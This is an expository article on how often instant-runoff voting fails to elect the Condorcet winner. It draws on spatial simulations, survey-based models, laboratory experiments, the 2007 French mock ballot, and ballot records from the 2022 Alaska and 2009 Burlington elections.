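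### Rates by model

The table converts the efficiencies into failure rates. Ranges cover correlated and independent issues.

| Model | Candidates | Condorcet failures under IRV | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rankings | 3 | 4% | Merrill |
| Random rankings | 5 | 11% | Merrill |
| Random rankings | 10 | 22% | Merrill |
| Line, even spread | 3 | 19% | exact calculation |
| Line, one peak, dispersion 1.5 | 3 | 5.5% | numerical integration |
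| Line, one peak, dispersion 1.0 | 3 | 15% | numerical integration |
| Line, one peak, dispersion 0.5 | 3 | 43% | numerical integration |
| Line, two equal clusters | 3 | about 27% | numerical integration |
| Two issues, two equal clusters on each | 3 | at least 11% | McCune and Wilson |
| Four issues, high dispersion | 4 | 16% | Chamberlin and Cohen |
| Four issues, medium dispersion | 4 | 40% | Chamberlin and Cohen |
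| Four issues, low dispersion | 4 | 68% | Chamberlin and Cohen |
| Two issues, dispersion 1.0 | 5 | 17–22% | Merrill |
| Two issues, dispersion 0.5 | 5 | 62–66% | Merrill |
| Four issues, dispersion 1.0 | 5 | 3–14% | Merrill |
| Four issues, dispersion 0.5 | 5 | 28–50% | Merrill |

At dispersion 1.0 with four issues, Chamberlin and Cohen report a 40 percent failure rate with four candidates, while Merrill reports at most 14 percent with five. These results are hard to reconcile because more candidates should make failures more common. The two studies may have defined their distributions differently, so comparisons within each study are safer than comparisons between them.

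Within each study, how widely the candidates are spread has the largest effect. Halving the spread raises the failure rate by 25 to 45 percentage points in Merrill's simulations and by 28 in the one-dimensional model. Going from two issues to four lowers it by 8 to 34 points. In the one-dimensional model, replacing a single peak of voters with two equal clusters adds about 12 points if the candidates spread out along with the voters. If the candidates stayed where they were, their spread relative to the voters would fall and the increase would be larger. With random rankings, going from three candidates to ten adds 18 points.

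Candidate dispersion is also the assumption that is hardest to justify from an invented electorate. Failures become common if candidates bunch together to compete for the median voter, and rarer if primaries and loyal supporters hold them apart. *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* warns that the strong performance of Condorcet rules in theoretical models may not carry over to real elections. One way to narrow the range is to take voters' positions from surveys, as *A Head-to-Head Comparison of Alternative Voting Rules* (Zhang, Killewald and colleagues, 2025) did for simulated US Senate elections.

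## Simulations built on survey data

Atkinson and colleagues drew their voters from the Cooperative Election Study (CES), an academic survey of more than 50,000 Americans. They simulated elections in every state under Alaska's system, in which four finalists compete by IRV, and compared the winners with those of a Condorcet rule. They measured each winner's distance from the state's median voter, treating closer winners as more moderate.

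### Placing voters by party

CES respondents can identify as strong or "not so strong" Democrats or Republicans, and those who choose neither party can name one they lean toward. Atkinson and colleagues divided a line from −0.5 to 0.5 into five equal segments. They put strong Democrats on the far left, strong Republicans on the far right, weaker partisans and leaners in the segments next to them, and everyone else in the middle. For each state, they generated 100,000 voters in proportion to the survey answers and placed each one at a random position within its segment.

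Most states' voter distributions had two peaks because so many respondents call themselves strong partisans. The exceptions were mostly states that lean heavily toward one party, such as Massachusetts and North Dakota.

In each simulated election, four voters picked at random became the candidates, and every voter ranked all four from nearest to farthest. The published article used 100,000 elections per state, while an earlier draft, which Foley summarized on the Election Law Blog, used 250,000. Condorcet winners tended to be closer to the median voter than IRV winners in all states. The difference was much larger in states with two peaks because, as in Atkinson and Ganz's model of a moderate between two partisans, a candidate near the median gets few first preferences when few voters are near the median.

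Atkinson and colleagues concluded that IRV performs worst where polarization is greatest, even though its supporters present it as a cure for polarization. They recommend other ways of counting ranked ballots.

In *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*, David McCune and seven coauthors rebuilt this model using a different survey question. With complete ballots, their results largely matched the originals. In Alaska, IRV winners were on average 0.132 from the median voter and Condorcet winners 0.097, so IRV winners were 36 percent farther away. Averaged over all states, IRV winners were about 41 percent farther away.

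### Placing voters by ideology

McCune and coauthors doubted that party loyalty measures position well. Someone far to the left may consider the Democrats too moderate to identify strongly with them, and someone with no party may be a right-wing libertarian. They used respondents' ratings of themselves on a seven-point scale from "very liberal" to "very conservative", and gave each answer a segment about 0.14 wide. The resulting electorates usually have three peaks (liberal, middle of the road and conservative), because few people describe themselves as "somewhat" liberal or conservative.

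To study polarization, McCune and coauthors also made a two-peaked version of each state by moving middle-of-the-road respondents who identified with or leaned toward a party. Strong Democrats and Democratic leaners joined the liberals, "not so strong" Democrats joined the somewhat liberal group, and Republicans joined the corresponding conservative groups. Someone who answers both "middle of the road" and "strong Democrat" is therefore a centrist in the original version but a liberal in the two-peaked one. The survey answers aren't enough to determine which placement is right, and they don't claim that either version matches a real electorate.

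They simulated elections in the 50 states and the District of Columbia with three or four candidates, again picked at random from the voters. They ran 100,000 elections for each combination of state, electorate, number of candidates and model of voter behavior, for a total of more than 122 million.

### Six models of voter behavior

| Model | What voters do | Basis for the numbers |
|---|---|---|
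| Ideal | Everyone votes, ranks every candidate and knows where each one stands | Same assumptions as Atkinson and colleagues |
| Ideological truncation | Voters leave out candidates more than 0.37 away, or 0.26 away if there are four candidates | Produces roughly as many bullet votes as real American elections |
| Random truncation | With three candidates, 35% of voters rank only one. With four, 34% rank one and 20% rank two | Rates from real American elections |
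| Abstention | People vote only if a candidate is within 0.14 | Produces turnout of 60–70% with three candidates, as in the 2024 presidential election |
| Noise | Each voter misjudges each candidate's position by up to 0.14 in either direction | No data |
| Most realistic | Combines ideological truncation, abstention and noise | As above |

In the real elections studied, the median share of bullet votes was 35 percent with three candidates and 34 percent with four. McCune and coauthors chose the distance cutoffs so that the simulated rates across all states would be close to these overall. With four candidates and two peaks, the typical simulated rate ranges from 19 percent in the District of Columbia to 41 percent in Nevada.

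In both truncation models, every voter still ranks a favorite, so the first count is the same as in the ideal model. Truncation can affect IRV only through later transfers.

McCune and coauthors chose the size of the noise by judging what mistakes voters could plausibly make. A voter might mistake a somewhat conservative candidate for a centrist, but not for a liberal. Even so, the noise changes about 35 percent of ballots with three candidates and 55 percent with four. They call the model with all three features "most realistic," but they don't know whether it is more realistic than the model with ideological truncation alone.

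### The gap between the two rules

With four candidates and two-peaked electorates, the average distances from the median voter across all states were:

| Model | Condorcet winner | IRV winner | Difference | IRV winner's extra distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.101 | 0.142 | 0.041 | 40.6% |
| Noise | 0.101 | 0.141 | 0.040 | 40% |
| Abstention | 0.140 | 0.182 | 0.042 | 30% |
| Random truncation | 0.129 | 0.152 | 0.023 | 18% |
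| Most realistic | 0.173 | 0.183 | 0.010 | 5.8% |
| Ideological truncation | 0.144 | 0.148 | 0.004 | 2.8% |

Ideological truncation almost eliminates the gap between IRV and Condorcet winners, mainly because Condorcet winners become less moderate. They move outward from 0.101 to 0.144, while IRV winners move only from 0.142 to 0.148. Both kinds of winner are farther out in the most realistic model than in the ideal one. The advantage of Condorcet winners over plurality winners also shrinks, since plurality winners move only from 0.197 to 0.203.

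Abstention lowers the IRV winner's extra distance from the median, relative to the Condorcet winner's, from 41 to 30 percent, but the absolute gap grows slightly, to 0.042. The percentage falls only because the Condorcet winner is now farther from the median too. Those who vote in this model rank every candidate by distance, so the Condorcet winner is the candidate nearest the median participant. The median participant may be far from the median of the whole electorate if people on one side abstain because no candidate is close enough to them.

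In these simulations, noise hardly changes where the winners stand, even though it changes more than half of the ballots. In each pairwise contest it mostly affects voters near the midpoint between the two candidates, and their mistakes in one direction roughly cancel those in the other. Merrill, by contrast, had found that uncertainty raised many rules' Condorcet efficiency.

The drop from 40.6 to 2.8 percent comes from the combination in which the two rules differ most under ideal conditions. The extra distance of IRV winners in all four combinations, calculated from the average distances, is:

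| Electorate | Candidates | Ideal | Ideological truncation | Most realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two peaks | 3 | 16% | 10% | 10% |
| Two peaks | 4 | 41% | 3% | 6% |
| Three peaks | 3 | 11% | 10% | 3% |
| Three peaks | 4 | 30% | 6% | 8% |

With three candidates, the gap is much smaller even without truncation, and ideological truncation removes less of it. Even the largest average gap, 0.041, is less than a third of the step from "liberal" to "somewhat liberal" on the survey's scale, although the two winners may be far apart in some elections.

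The Borda and Bucklin rules elected more moderate candidates than either IRV or a Condorcet rule in the most realistic model. The Borda rule elects the candidate with the highest Borda score. The Bucklin rule counts first preferences, then adds second rankings, then third, until a candidate has been counted on a majority of ballots. With four candidates and two peaks, Bucklin winners were closest to the median on average in 29 states and Borda winners in 21, counting the District of Columbia as a state. IRV winners were closest only in Vermont, and Condorcet winners were not closest in any state.

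### How missing rankings change the Condorcet winner

As in the earlier examples with bullet votes, a centrist can lose the pairwise majorities needed to be the Condorcet winner when voters leave some candidates unranked. With a distance cutoff, the voters farthest from the centrist don't rank that candidate, so the centrist loses their support.

Take 100 voters and three candidates on the same line, with L at −0.30, M at 0 and R at 0.26. Voters leave out anyone more than 0.37 away:

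| Voters | Position | Full ranking | Ballot with the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | −0.42 | L, M, R | L |
| 25 | −0.25 | L, M, R | L, M |
| 12 | 0 | M, R, L | M, R, L |
| 27 | 0.25 | R, M, L | R, M |
| 18 | 0.42 | R, M, L | R |

With full rankings, M beats L by 57 to 43 and R by 55 to 45. With the cutoff, M loses to L by 39 to 43, because the 18 voters on the far right no longer express their preference for M over L. M also loses to R by 37 to 45, because the 18 voters on the far left no longer express their preference for M over R. R beats L by 57 to 43 and becomes the Condorcet winner.

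With or without the cutoff, IRV eliminates M, who has 12 first preferences, and R then beats L by 57 to 43 and wins. This is a center squeeze under full rankings, but with the cutoff the Condorcet rule also elects R, even though the voters and candidates are the same.

The cutoff is shorter with four candidates (0.26) than with three (0.37), so fewer voters rank centrists. At 0.26, no "very liberal" voters and only about a third of "liberal" ones would rank a candidate at 0 who wasn't their favorite. At 0.37, all "liberal" voters would. This probably helps explain why, in the two-peaked electorates, ideological truncation moves the average Condorcet winner outward by 0.043 with four candidates but only 0.008 with three.

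The implications for IRV depend on why voters leave candidates unranked. If voters on the far right don't care whether M or L wins, M has no majority over L, and the result with truncated ballots is the right one. If they do care but didn't rank both, a majority still prefers M to either opponent, but neither rule can take this into account because the ballots don't show it. The second possibility weakens the case that a Condorcet rule would elect moderates in practice, but it doesn't make IRV better at electing them.

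### Differences between states

States differ both in the size of the original gap and in how much of it survives. For four candidates and two peaks, the five states that McCune and coauthors examined most closely give these figures for the IRV winner's extra distance:

| State | Ideal | Ideological truncation | Most realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | 36% | 9% | 23% |
| California | 41% | 5% | 3% |
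| Michigan | 41% | 0% | 8% |
| South Carolina | 48% | 3% | 6% |
| Vermont | 14% | 1% | 0% |

Across all states, the ideal gap was largest where voters were widely spread but fairly evenly balanced between left and right. This supports Atkinson and colleagues' conclusion about polarized states, as long as voters rank every candidate.

Alaska is especially relevant because it uses this system, and about two thirds of its gap remains in the most realistic model. But that result depends on the two-peaked electorate. If Alaska's middle-of-the-road voters stay in the middle, IRV winners are only 12 percent farther out in the ideal model and 2 percent in the most realistic one. How moderates who identify with a party are classified therefore affects Alaska's result at least as much as how voters fill in their ballots.

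The effect of each form of truncation also varies by state. In Tennessee, which leans strongly right, the distance cutoff closed much of the gap but random truncation did not. With two peaks and four candidates, random truncation had its largest effect in evenly balanced states. With three peaks this pattern reversed, and McCune and coauthors could not explain why.

### Average distance and different winners

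Two voting rules can elect equally moderate candidates on average and still often produce different winners. If the median voter is at 0 and one rule always elects a candidate at −0.1 while the other always elects one at 0.1, the average distance from the median voter is 0.1 under both rules, but the winners are never the same.

In Michigan, with four candidates, three peaks and the most realistic model, IRV winners are on average 0.116 from the median, slightly closer than Condorcet winners at 0.122. Yet the two rules pick different winners in about 35 percent of elections. IRV elects more somewhat liberal or middle-of-the-road candidates, while the Condorcet rule elects more somewhat conservative ones. IRV also gives candidates on the far right a slightly better chance of winning.

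More than 99 percent of McCune and coauthors' simulated elections have a Condorcet winner, so nearly all of the disagreements in Michigan must be Condorcet failures on the ballots cast. The small gap in average distance therefore doesn't mean that IRV rarely eliminates the Condorcet winner.

The disagreement rate is also central to a dispute over Atkinson and colleagues' results. Hill (2025), in *Shaky political "science" misses mark on ranked choice voting*, quotes their article as finding that IRV elects the Condorcet winner in only 60 percent of elections. The implied 40 percent failure rate is unrelated to the 40.6 percent extra distance in the later replication. Hill, who defends ranked-choice voting, argues that the simulations are unrealistic because IRV has elected the Condorcet winner in about 99 percent of real elections.

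Truncated ballots alone probably can't explain a difference that large, since the 35 percent rate in Michigan already includes them. The choice of candidates is probably another reason. The simulated candidates are four voters picked at random, with no parties, primaries or incumbents, whereas real contests often have a clear favorite or candidates with little support. A Condorcet failure is impossible when one candidate has a majority of first preferences.

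### What the survey leaves open

The survey data replaces the assumption about where voters stand, but all of these models still assume that candidates are random voters, so relative dispersion is about 1.0. In the earlier simulations, halving the dispersion had the largest effect on how often IRV eliminated the Condorcet winner. The CES results don't show what would happen if candidates moved toward the median or if each party nominated someone near its own peak.

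McCune and coauthors acknowledge that the distance cutoff is only one way to model short ballots. They give the example of a voter at −0.5 choosing among candidates at −0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Under the cutoff, this voter ranks only the nearest candidate, but a voter who strongly dislikes the candidate at 0.4 might rank all three to make sure that candidate comes last. If many distant voters do this, centrists recover part of their pairwise support.

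The cutoff is also calibrated only to the share of bullet votes, so it doesn't fix how often voters in a four-candidate race rank two nearby candidates and leave out the centrist. Random truncation matches the share of real ballots that rank exactly two candidates, and it closes less than half of the absolute gap in the two-peaked electorates. Short ballots therefore weaken the advantage of Condorcet rules in both models, but whether that advantage nearly disappears depends on which voters leave candidates out.

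Voters might also rank more candidates if a Condorcet rule made those rankings more useful, which would make the ideal model more realistic. McCune and coauthors see no strong reason to expect longer ballots, because voters already cast short ones under IRV without any real incentive to, and they note that some candidates might encourage bullet voting under a Condorcet rule. Only elections held under such a rule could show which effect is stronger.

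### Ratings of real politicians

Surveys in which people rate real politicians can be used to simulate elections without inventing candidates or placing anyone on a left-right line. Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015), in *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*, used the Politbarometer, a roughly monthly German survey that collects numerical ratings. For every possible group of three politicians in each of 610 surveys between 1977 and 2008, they ranked the three for each respondent who had rated them all. This produced 126,637 simulated elections. They built another 847 from American ratings of politicians in presidential election years.

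Each rule's score was the percentage of elections in which it elected the candidate with the highest total rating. On the German data, IRV scored 94.45 percent. A modified version that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise the IRV winner, scored 95.16 percent.

These two scores imply that IRV failed to elect a Condorcet winner in between 0.7 and 10.4 percent of elections. The two rules elect different candidates only when IRV fails in this way, so the failures must be at least as common as the 0.7-point difference between the scores. In every failure, at least one of the two winners lacks the highest total rating. The IRV winner lacks it in 5.55 percent of all elections and the modified rule's winner in 4.84 percent, so failures can't exceed the sum of the two, 10.4 percent.

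The true rate is therefore between 0.7 and 10.4 percent. The upper limit is below the 15 percent calculated earlier for three candidates spread as widely as a one-peaked electorate, and far below the 27 percent for two equal clusters.

One reason may be that real preferences don't fit a single line. Green-Armytage and colleagues compared the scores of 54 voting rules across several sources of elections. The German scores correlated at 0.99 with those from a spatial model with eight issues, but at only 0.59 with those from a one-issue model. They also point out that on a line only the two outermost candidates can be anyone's last choice, which they call "totally inconsistent" with rankings in real elections with several candidates. A politician's popularity can also affect ratings, and a popular centrist may attract more first preferences than position alone would predict.

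The German groups of three weren't actual contests, though. A group could include two members of the same party, who would be unlikely to run against each other for one office, and respondents rated each politician without having to choose among them.

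## Experiments in the laboratory and at polling places

Researchers running simulations have to assume how people fill in their ballots, but in experiments they can observe it. In the laboratory, they can set voters' preferences by paying each voter an amount that depends on who wins, and at a polling place they can record voters' preferences on ranked ballots.

### Paid voters on a line from 0 to 20

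*Strategic, sincere, and heuristic voting under four election rules* (Van der Straeten, Laslier and colleagues, 2010) reports elections with 734 students in Paris, Lille and Montreal. The students voted in 23 groups, 17 with 21 voters and six with about 63. Five candidates had fixed positions on a line from 0 to 20: A at 1, B at 6, C at 10, D at 14 and E at 19. Voters drew their own positions, with one voter at each whole number from 0 to 20, or three in the large groups.

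Voters earned 20 euros or Canadian dollars minus their distance from the winner, so a voter at 11 earned 19 if C won, 15 if B won and 10 if A won. Only one election, drawn at random at the end, counted for payment. Voters knew how positions were distributed and saw the results after each election, but they couldn't talk to each other.

Each group voted four times in a row under one rule, then drew new positions and changed to another rule. All 23 groups used plurality and the two-round system. Six groups of 21 voters also used approval voting, and four other groups of 21 voters also used IRV.

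C is the Condorcet winner. In a contest between C and either B or D, 12 of the 21 voters are nearer to C, eight are nearer to the rival and one is halfway between. Voters also earn the most on average when C wins, 14.8 euros compared with 14 euros when B or D wins.

### What sincere ballots would produce

The midpoints between the candidates are at 3.5, 8, 12 and 16.5. In a large electorate spread evenly along the line, sincere ballots would give these percentages:

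| | A (1) | B (6) | C (10) | D (14) | E (19) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First count | 17.5 | 22.5 | 20 | 22.5 | 17.5 |
| After A and E are out | – | 40 | 20 | 40 | – |
| After C is out | – | 50 | – | 50 | – |

As in Grofman and Feld's five-candidate example, the extreme candidates' votes go to the centrist's neighbors, and C drops out third.

With only 21 voters, the outcome is less certain. Three voters are nearest to C and four are nearest to each of the other candidates. The remaining two, at 8 and 12, are each halfway between C and a moderate. If both rank the moderate first, C has three votes and is eliminated immediately. If either ranks C first, four candidates tie for last place with four votes each, and C can win if B or D loses a tie. If those two voters choose at random and ties are broken by lot, C has a 13 in 48 chance of winning, or about 27 percent. Van der Straeten and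 colleagues write that C is always eliminated before the last round, but they don't discuss these ties.

In the experiment, C won none of the 16 IRV elections, while B won 11 and D won five. The table compares the four rules, and its last column gives C's chance of winning in a group of 21 if everyone votes sincerely, calculated in the same way.

| Rule | Elections | C's wins | C's chance with sincere votes |
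|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 92 | 45 (49%) | 25% |
| Two-round | 92 | 51 (55%) | 38% |
| Approval | 24 | 19 (79%) | – |
| IRV | 16 | 0 | 27% |

The approval row has no sincere figure because a sincere voter can approve of one candidate or several. The published summary gives 54 percent for the two-round system, but its election-by-election results add up to 51 wins. A and E never won under any rule.

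### Where strategic voting helped the centrist

Strategic voting helped C most under approval voting. C won three of the six elections held first, four of those held second, and all of those held third and fourth. If B is leading, the majority who prefer C to B have a reason to approve of C. Once C leads, the same majority has a reason to keep approving of C, while each rival attracts only the minority who prefer that rival to C. This kind of reasoning correctly predicted 87 percent of voters' decisions to approve or not.

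Under plurality, strategic voting helped C about half the time. By the fourth election, only 45 percent of votes went to the voter's nearest candidate, because most people had switched to one of two front-runners. These were always two of B, C and D, and early results largely decided which two. When C was a front-runner, some supporters of the extreme candidate on the opposite side from the other front-runner voted for C to stop that rival.

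In two-round elections, voters concentrated on B, C and D. Supporters of A moved to B and supporters of E moved to D, as in an IRV count, so C came third increasingly often. In *Sorting Out Mechanical and Psychological Effects in Candidate Elections* (2012), Van der Straeten, Sauger and colleagues measured the effect by applying the two-round rule to the ballots from the plurality elections. They counted C as the winner whenever C reached the second round. On this measure, C would have won 71 percent of the time with the plurality ballots, compared with 58 percent with the actual two-round ballots. C's chance fell from 67 percent in the first two-round election to 48 percent in the fourth.

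Strategic voting could also have elected C under IRV. If the voters at 7, 8, 12 and 13 had ranked C first and everyone else had voted sincerely, the first count would have been A 4, B 3, C 7, D 3, E 4. B and D would have been eliminated first, and C would have won. The voters at 8 and 12 like C as much as their nearest moderate, so only the voters at 7 and 13 would have had to rank C above a candidate they preferred. The voter at 7 earns 17 if C wins, but an average of 16 from an even chance of B (19) or D (13).

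People seem to find this reasoning difficult or unconvincing. It also applies in two-round elections, where Van der Straeten and colleagues found 91 cases in which a voter near B or D would have done better to abandon the nearest candidate. The voter did so in only 17. Voters near B and D rarely abandoned a strong candidate to help a safer one, although supporters of A and E readily abandoned hopeless candidates.

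Van der Straeten and colleagues conclude that people voted sincerely under IRV, because 91 percent of the pairwise rankings on their ballots matched their payoffs. This measure is lenient, since a ballot with five candidates contains ten pairs and a voter who swaps the top two still gets 90 percent of them right.

A later experiment found that voters often make this swap. In *How Do People Vote Under Instant Runoff Voting?*, Dellis and Kröger (2024) showed participants the ballots of computerized voters and then asked them to vote in elections with three or four candidates. Everyone first had to pass a test on the rules. Few IRV ballots were sincere, and many participants reversed the order of their two favorites, which they did less often under the Borda rule. They would have earned more under IRV if they had voted as they did under Borda, so much of their insincere voting was not good strategy.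 Dellis and Kröger chose the computerized votes so that several kinds of strategy would be useful, so sincere ballots may be more common in other elections.

In the Paris sessions, C would still have been eliminated even if all 21 voters had swapped their first and second choices. A and E would have gone out first, with two votes each. C would then have had at most six votes, while B and D would each have had at least seven.

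The IRV result also depends on where the researchers placed the candidates. If B had stood at 3 and D at 17, with voters spread evenly, C would have started with 35 percent and won. The experiment can show how people vote when a centrist has close rivals on both sides, but not how often real centrists face such rivals.

### François Bayrou in 2007

Voters and parties determined the line-up in the French presidential election of 2007. The centrist François Bayrou ran against Nicolas Sarkozy on the right, Ségolène Royal on the left and nine smaller candidates. For *A "winner" under any voting rule?*, Farvaque, Jayet and Ragot (2009) set up a mock polling station next to the official one in two voting districts of Faches-Thumesnil, a town near Lille. On the day of the first round, people who had just voted could rank the twelve candidates there. Other French researchers tested approval voting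 and graded ballots at polling places in 2002 and 2007, but this experiment used an IRV count.

About 60 percent of the districts' voters took part, and 893 of their 960 ballots were valid. Ranking twelve candidates didn't put many people off. Some 41 percent of the valid ballots ranked all of them, and only 3 percent ranked just one. The main stages of the count, in percent, were:

| | Sarkozy | Royal | Bayrou |
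|---|---|---|---|
| First count | 32.81 | 22.28 | 21.16 |
| Three candidates left | 40.55 | 32.00 | 27.45 |
| Last round | 54.15 | 45.85 | – |

Bayrou was the Condorcet winner on these ballots. He beat Sarkozy by 52 to 48, Royal by 60 to 40, and each of the other nine candidates. IRV eliminated him in third place and elected Sarkozy, an example of center squeeze.

Transfers widened Bayrou's deficit to Royal from 1.1 points at the start to 4.6 points when he was eliminated. When the far-left candidate Olivier Besancenot was eliminated, Royal gained 6.8 points and Bayrou 4.2. When the far-right candidate Jean-Marie Le Pen was eliminated, Sarkozy gained 4.8 points and Bayrou 0.4. As in the five-candidate laboratory elections, votes from the extremes went mostly to the candidates on either side of the centrist.

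Farvaque and colleagues note that the preferences were not single-peaked, so the ballots don't fit a left-right line perfectly. Bayrou's percentages against Sarkozy and against Royal added up to 112. They would have added up to about 127 if every ballot had been complete and single-peaked, but some voters in each opposing camp ranked the other camp's candidate above Bayrou or ranked neither.

### How the participants differed from the country

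Farvaque and colleagues report a correlation above 0.99 between the official results in the two districts and those in the whole country. But this does not show whether the people who filled in the mock ballots were typical of their districts. The table compares their first preferences with the official first-round results, in percent.

| | Mock ballots | Official vote, two districts | Official vote, France |
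|---|---|---|---|
| Sarkozy | 32.8 | 29.7 | 31.2 |
| Royal | 22.3 | 25.5 | 25.9 |
| Bayrou | 21.2 | 19.7 | 18.6 |
| Le Pen | 6.7 | 12.1 | 10.4 |
| Besancenot | 6.5 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Seven others | 10.5 | 9.3 | 9.9 |

Le Pen's share on the mock ballots was little more than half of his official share in the same districts, perhaps because his supporters were less willing to take part. Some of the other differences may be because people voted differently under the two rules. For example, a left-wing voter might have voted for Royal officially to help her reach the second round, but ranked Besancenot first on the mock ballot.

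These differences matter most for Bayrou's narrow win over Sarkozy. Even if the participants had been a random sample, a 52 percent share of about 900 ballots would have a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the lead could be due to chance. The shortage of Le Pen supporters probably helped Bayrou, since most of them preferred Sarkozy to Royal and may also have preferred him to Bayrou. The shortage of Royal supporters probably hurt Bayrou. The result is more credible because national opinion polls also suggested that he would have beaten either rival head-to-head.

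It is more certain that IRV would have eliminated Bayrou nationally. He finished 7.3 points behind Royal in the official first round, a wider gap than on the mock ballots, and transfers in the Faches-Thumesnil mock count increased Royal's lead over him. The result of the mock count's last round was also close to that of the official second round, in which Sarkozy beat Royal 53% to 47% nationally.

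The mock ballots had no effect on who became president, and the candidates had campaigned for a two-round election. In a binding IRV election, Bayrou, Royal and Sarkozy would all have had a reason to ask Besancenot's and Le Pen's supporters for their second preferences.

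## Ballots from real elections

The mock ballots in Faches-Thumesnil did not decide an election, but some governments publish the rankings from binding IRV elections in files called cast vote records. The Alaska Division of Elections' *2022 Special General Election for U.S. Representative* (2022) offers one for download so that voters can confirm the result. The file contains the rankings on every scanned ballot but omits ballots that officials counted only by hand.

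### Recomputing the pairwise contests

An official round-by-round report usually doesn't contain enough information to identify a Condorcet winner. When IRV eliminates C, the report shows where C's ballots went, which settles the contest between L and R. Whether C would have beaten L or R head-to-head depends on the second choices of L's and R's voters, which the count never uses.

With the full record, anyone can add up those second choices. To compare X with Y, a researcher counts the ballots that rank X above Y and those that rank Y above X. A ballot that ranks only one of the two counts for that candidate, and a ballot that ranks neither counts for neither. Researchers must decide how to read irregular ballots, such as those that skip a ranking or give two candidates the same one, so their totals sometimes differ by a few votes.

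### Alaska, August 2022

Alaska held its first statewide IRV election on August 16, 2022, to fill the US House seat of Don Young, who had died in office. The candidates were Mary Peltola, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Nick Begich and former governor Sarah Palin.

Sources give two sets of first-round figures. RCVis' *Alaska House of Representatives Special Election*, a chart of the official count, starts with 74,817 votes for Peltola, 58,339 for Palin, 52,536 for Begich and 2,974 for write-in candidates. After the write-in candidates were eliminated and their ballots transferred, Peltola had 75,799 votes, Palin 58,973 and Begich 53,810. Begich was eliminated next, and Peltola beat Palin by 91,266 votes to 86,026.

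Graham-Squire and McCune (2022), in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*, and Clelland (2023), in *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election*, tabulated the cast vote record independently and got the same numbers:

| First choice | Begich second | Palin second | Peltola second | No second choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
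| Begich | – | 27,053 | 15,467 | 11,290 | 53,810 |
| Palin | 34,049 | – | 3,652 | 21,272 | 58,973 |
| Peltola | 47,407 | 4,645 | – | 23,747 | 75,799 |

Begich beats Peltola by 87,859 to 79,451 (52.5% to 47.5%) and Palin by 101,217 to 63,618 (61% to 39%), so he is the Condorcet winner. Palin loses both of her contests. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls* (2026) also identifies Begich as the Condorcet winner from these records.

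The ballots fit a left-right line with Begich in the middle. *A Majority Rule Philosophy for Instant Runoff Voting* (2023) places Palin to the right of Begich, and Peltola, the Democrat, belongs on the left. Among voters who gave a second choice, 90 percent of Palin's supporters and 91 percent of Peltola's chose Begich. Begich's supporters split 64 to 36 between Palin and Peltola, as expected of voters in the middle.

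Only the ballots that put Begich last contradict this order, which has him in the middle. These 8,297 ballots make up 6 percent of the ballots with a second choice. If Palin or Peltola were in the middle instead, 46 to 48 percent of the ballots with a second choice would contradict the order.

A good fit doesn't prove that ideology produced the rankings. Graham-Squire and McCune point out that a majority of Alaskans seemingly wanted a Republican but not Palin, who had a national profile and was unusually polarizing. A conservative who simply disliked Palin could rank Begich first and Peltola second, which would look the same as a centrist's ballot.

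About 30 percent of voters ranked only one candidate, but these bullet votes don't explain the result. To overturn Begich's head-to-head lead over Peltola, about 70 percent of the voters who ranked only Palin would have had to prefer Peltola to Begich. Only 10 percent of the Palin supporters who gave a second choice did. If the voters who ranked only Begich had split between Palin and Peltola like the rest of his supporters, Peltola would still have won the last round, by about 2,200 votes instead of 5,240.

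Begich was eliminated because he trailed Palin by 5,163 votes. If about 2,600 voters who ranked Palin first and Begich second had swapped the two, Palin would have been eliminated instead and Begich would have won. Graham-Squire and McCune also show that Peltola could have lost by gaining support. If 6,000 people who voted only for Palin had ranked Peltola first instead, Palin would have come last, and Begich would have beaten Peltola in the final round.

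Alaskans voted on the same seat again in November, with the same three candidates and a fourth who got less than 2 percent. Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, treat the August election as an unusually good opinion poll for the November one. Palin's supporters had clear evidence that she would lose to Peltola and that Begich might not. Few seem to have acted on it, because Palin again finished about 5,000 votes ahead of Begich. By November, Peltola had gained enough support to be the Condorcet winner, so her second victory was not a Condorcet failure.

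### Burlington, 2009

Five candidates ran for mayor of Burlington, Vermont, in March 2009. After two weaker candidates and the write-ins were eliminated, three remained: Bob Kiss, the Progressive incumbent; Andy Montroll, a Democrat; and Kurt Wright, a Republican. In *The failure of Instant Runoff to accomplish the purpose*, Bristow-Johnson (2023) gives the ballots at that stage. Bristow-Johnson lives in Burlington and campaigns for a different counting method, but Graham-Squire and McCune print nearly identical figures.

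| First choice | Kiss second | Montroll second | Wright second | No second choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiss | – | 2,043 | 370 | 568 | 2,981 |
| Montroll | 1,332 | – | 767 | 455 | 2,554 |
| Wright | 495 | 1,510 | – | 1,289 | 3,294 |

Montroll came last among the three remaining candidates and was eliminated, and Kiss then beat Wright by 4,313 votes to 4,061. Head-to-head, Montroll would have beaten Kiss by 4,064 to 3,476 and Wright by 4,597 to 3,664. He would also have beaten Dan Smith, an independent who had already been eliminated, by 4,570 to 2,997.

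The natural left-to-right order is Kiss, Montroll, Wright, and the ballots support it, though less strongly than in Alaska. Of the voters who gave a second choice, 85 percent of Kiss's supporters and 75 percent of Wright's chose Montroll. The other quarter of Wright's supporters ranked Kiss, the Progressive, above Montroll, the Democrat, which is inconsistent with a left-right line. Of all voters who gave a second choice, 13 percent put Montroll last.

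Wright's supporters were also the most likely to rank only one candidate, and 39 percent of them did. As in Alaska, these missing rankings probably made the Condorcet winner's lead look smaller than it was. Kiss would have needed the support of 73 percent of the voters who ranked only Wright to tie Montroll.

Bristow-Johnson focuses on the 1,510 voters who ranked Wright first and Montroll second. If 371 of them had put Montroll first, Wright would have come last, and Montroll would have beaten Kiss. These voters helped elect the candidate they liked least by ranking their favorite first. The city repealed IRV the following year.

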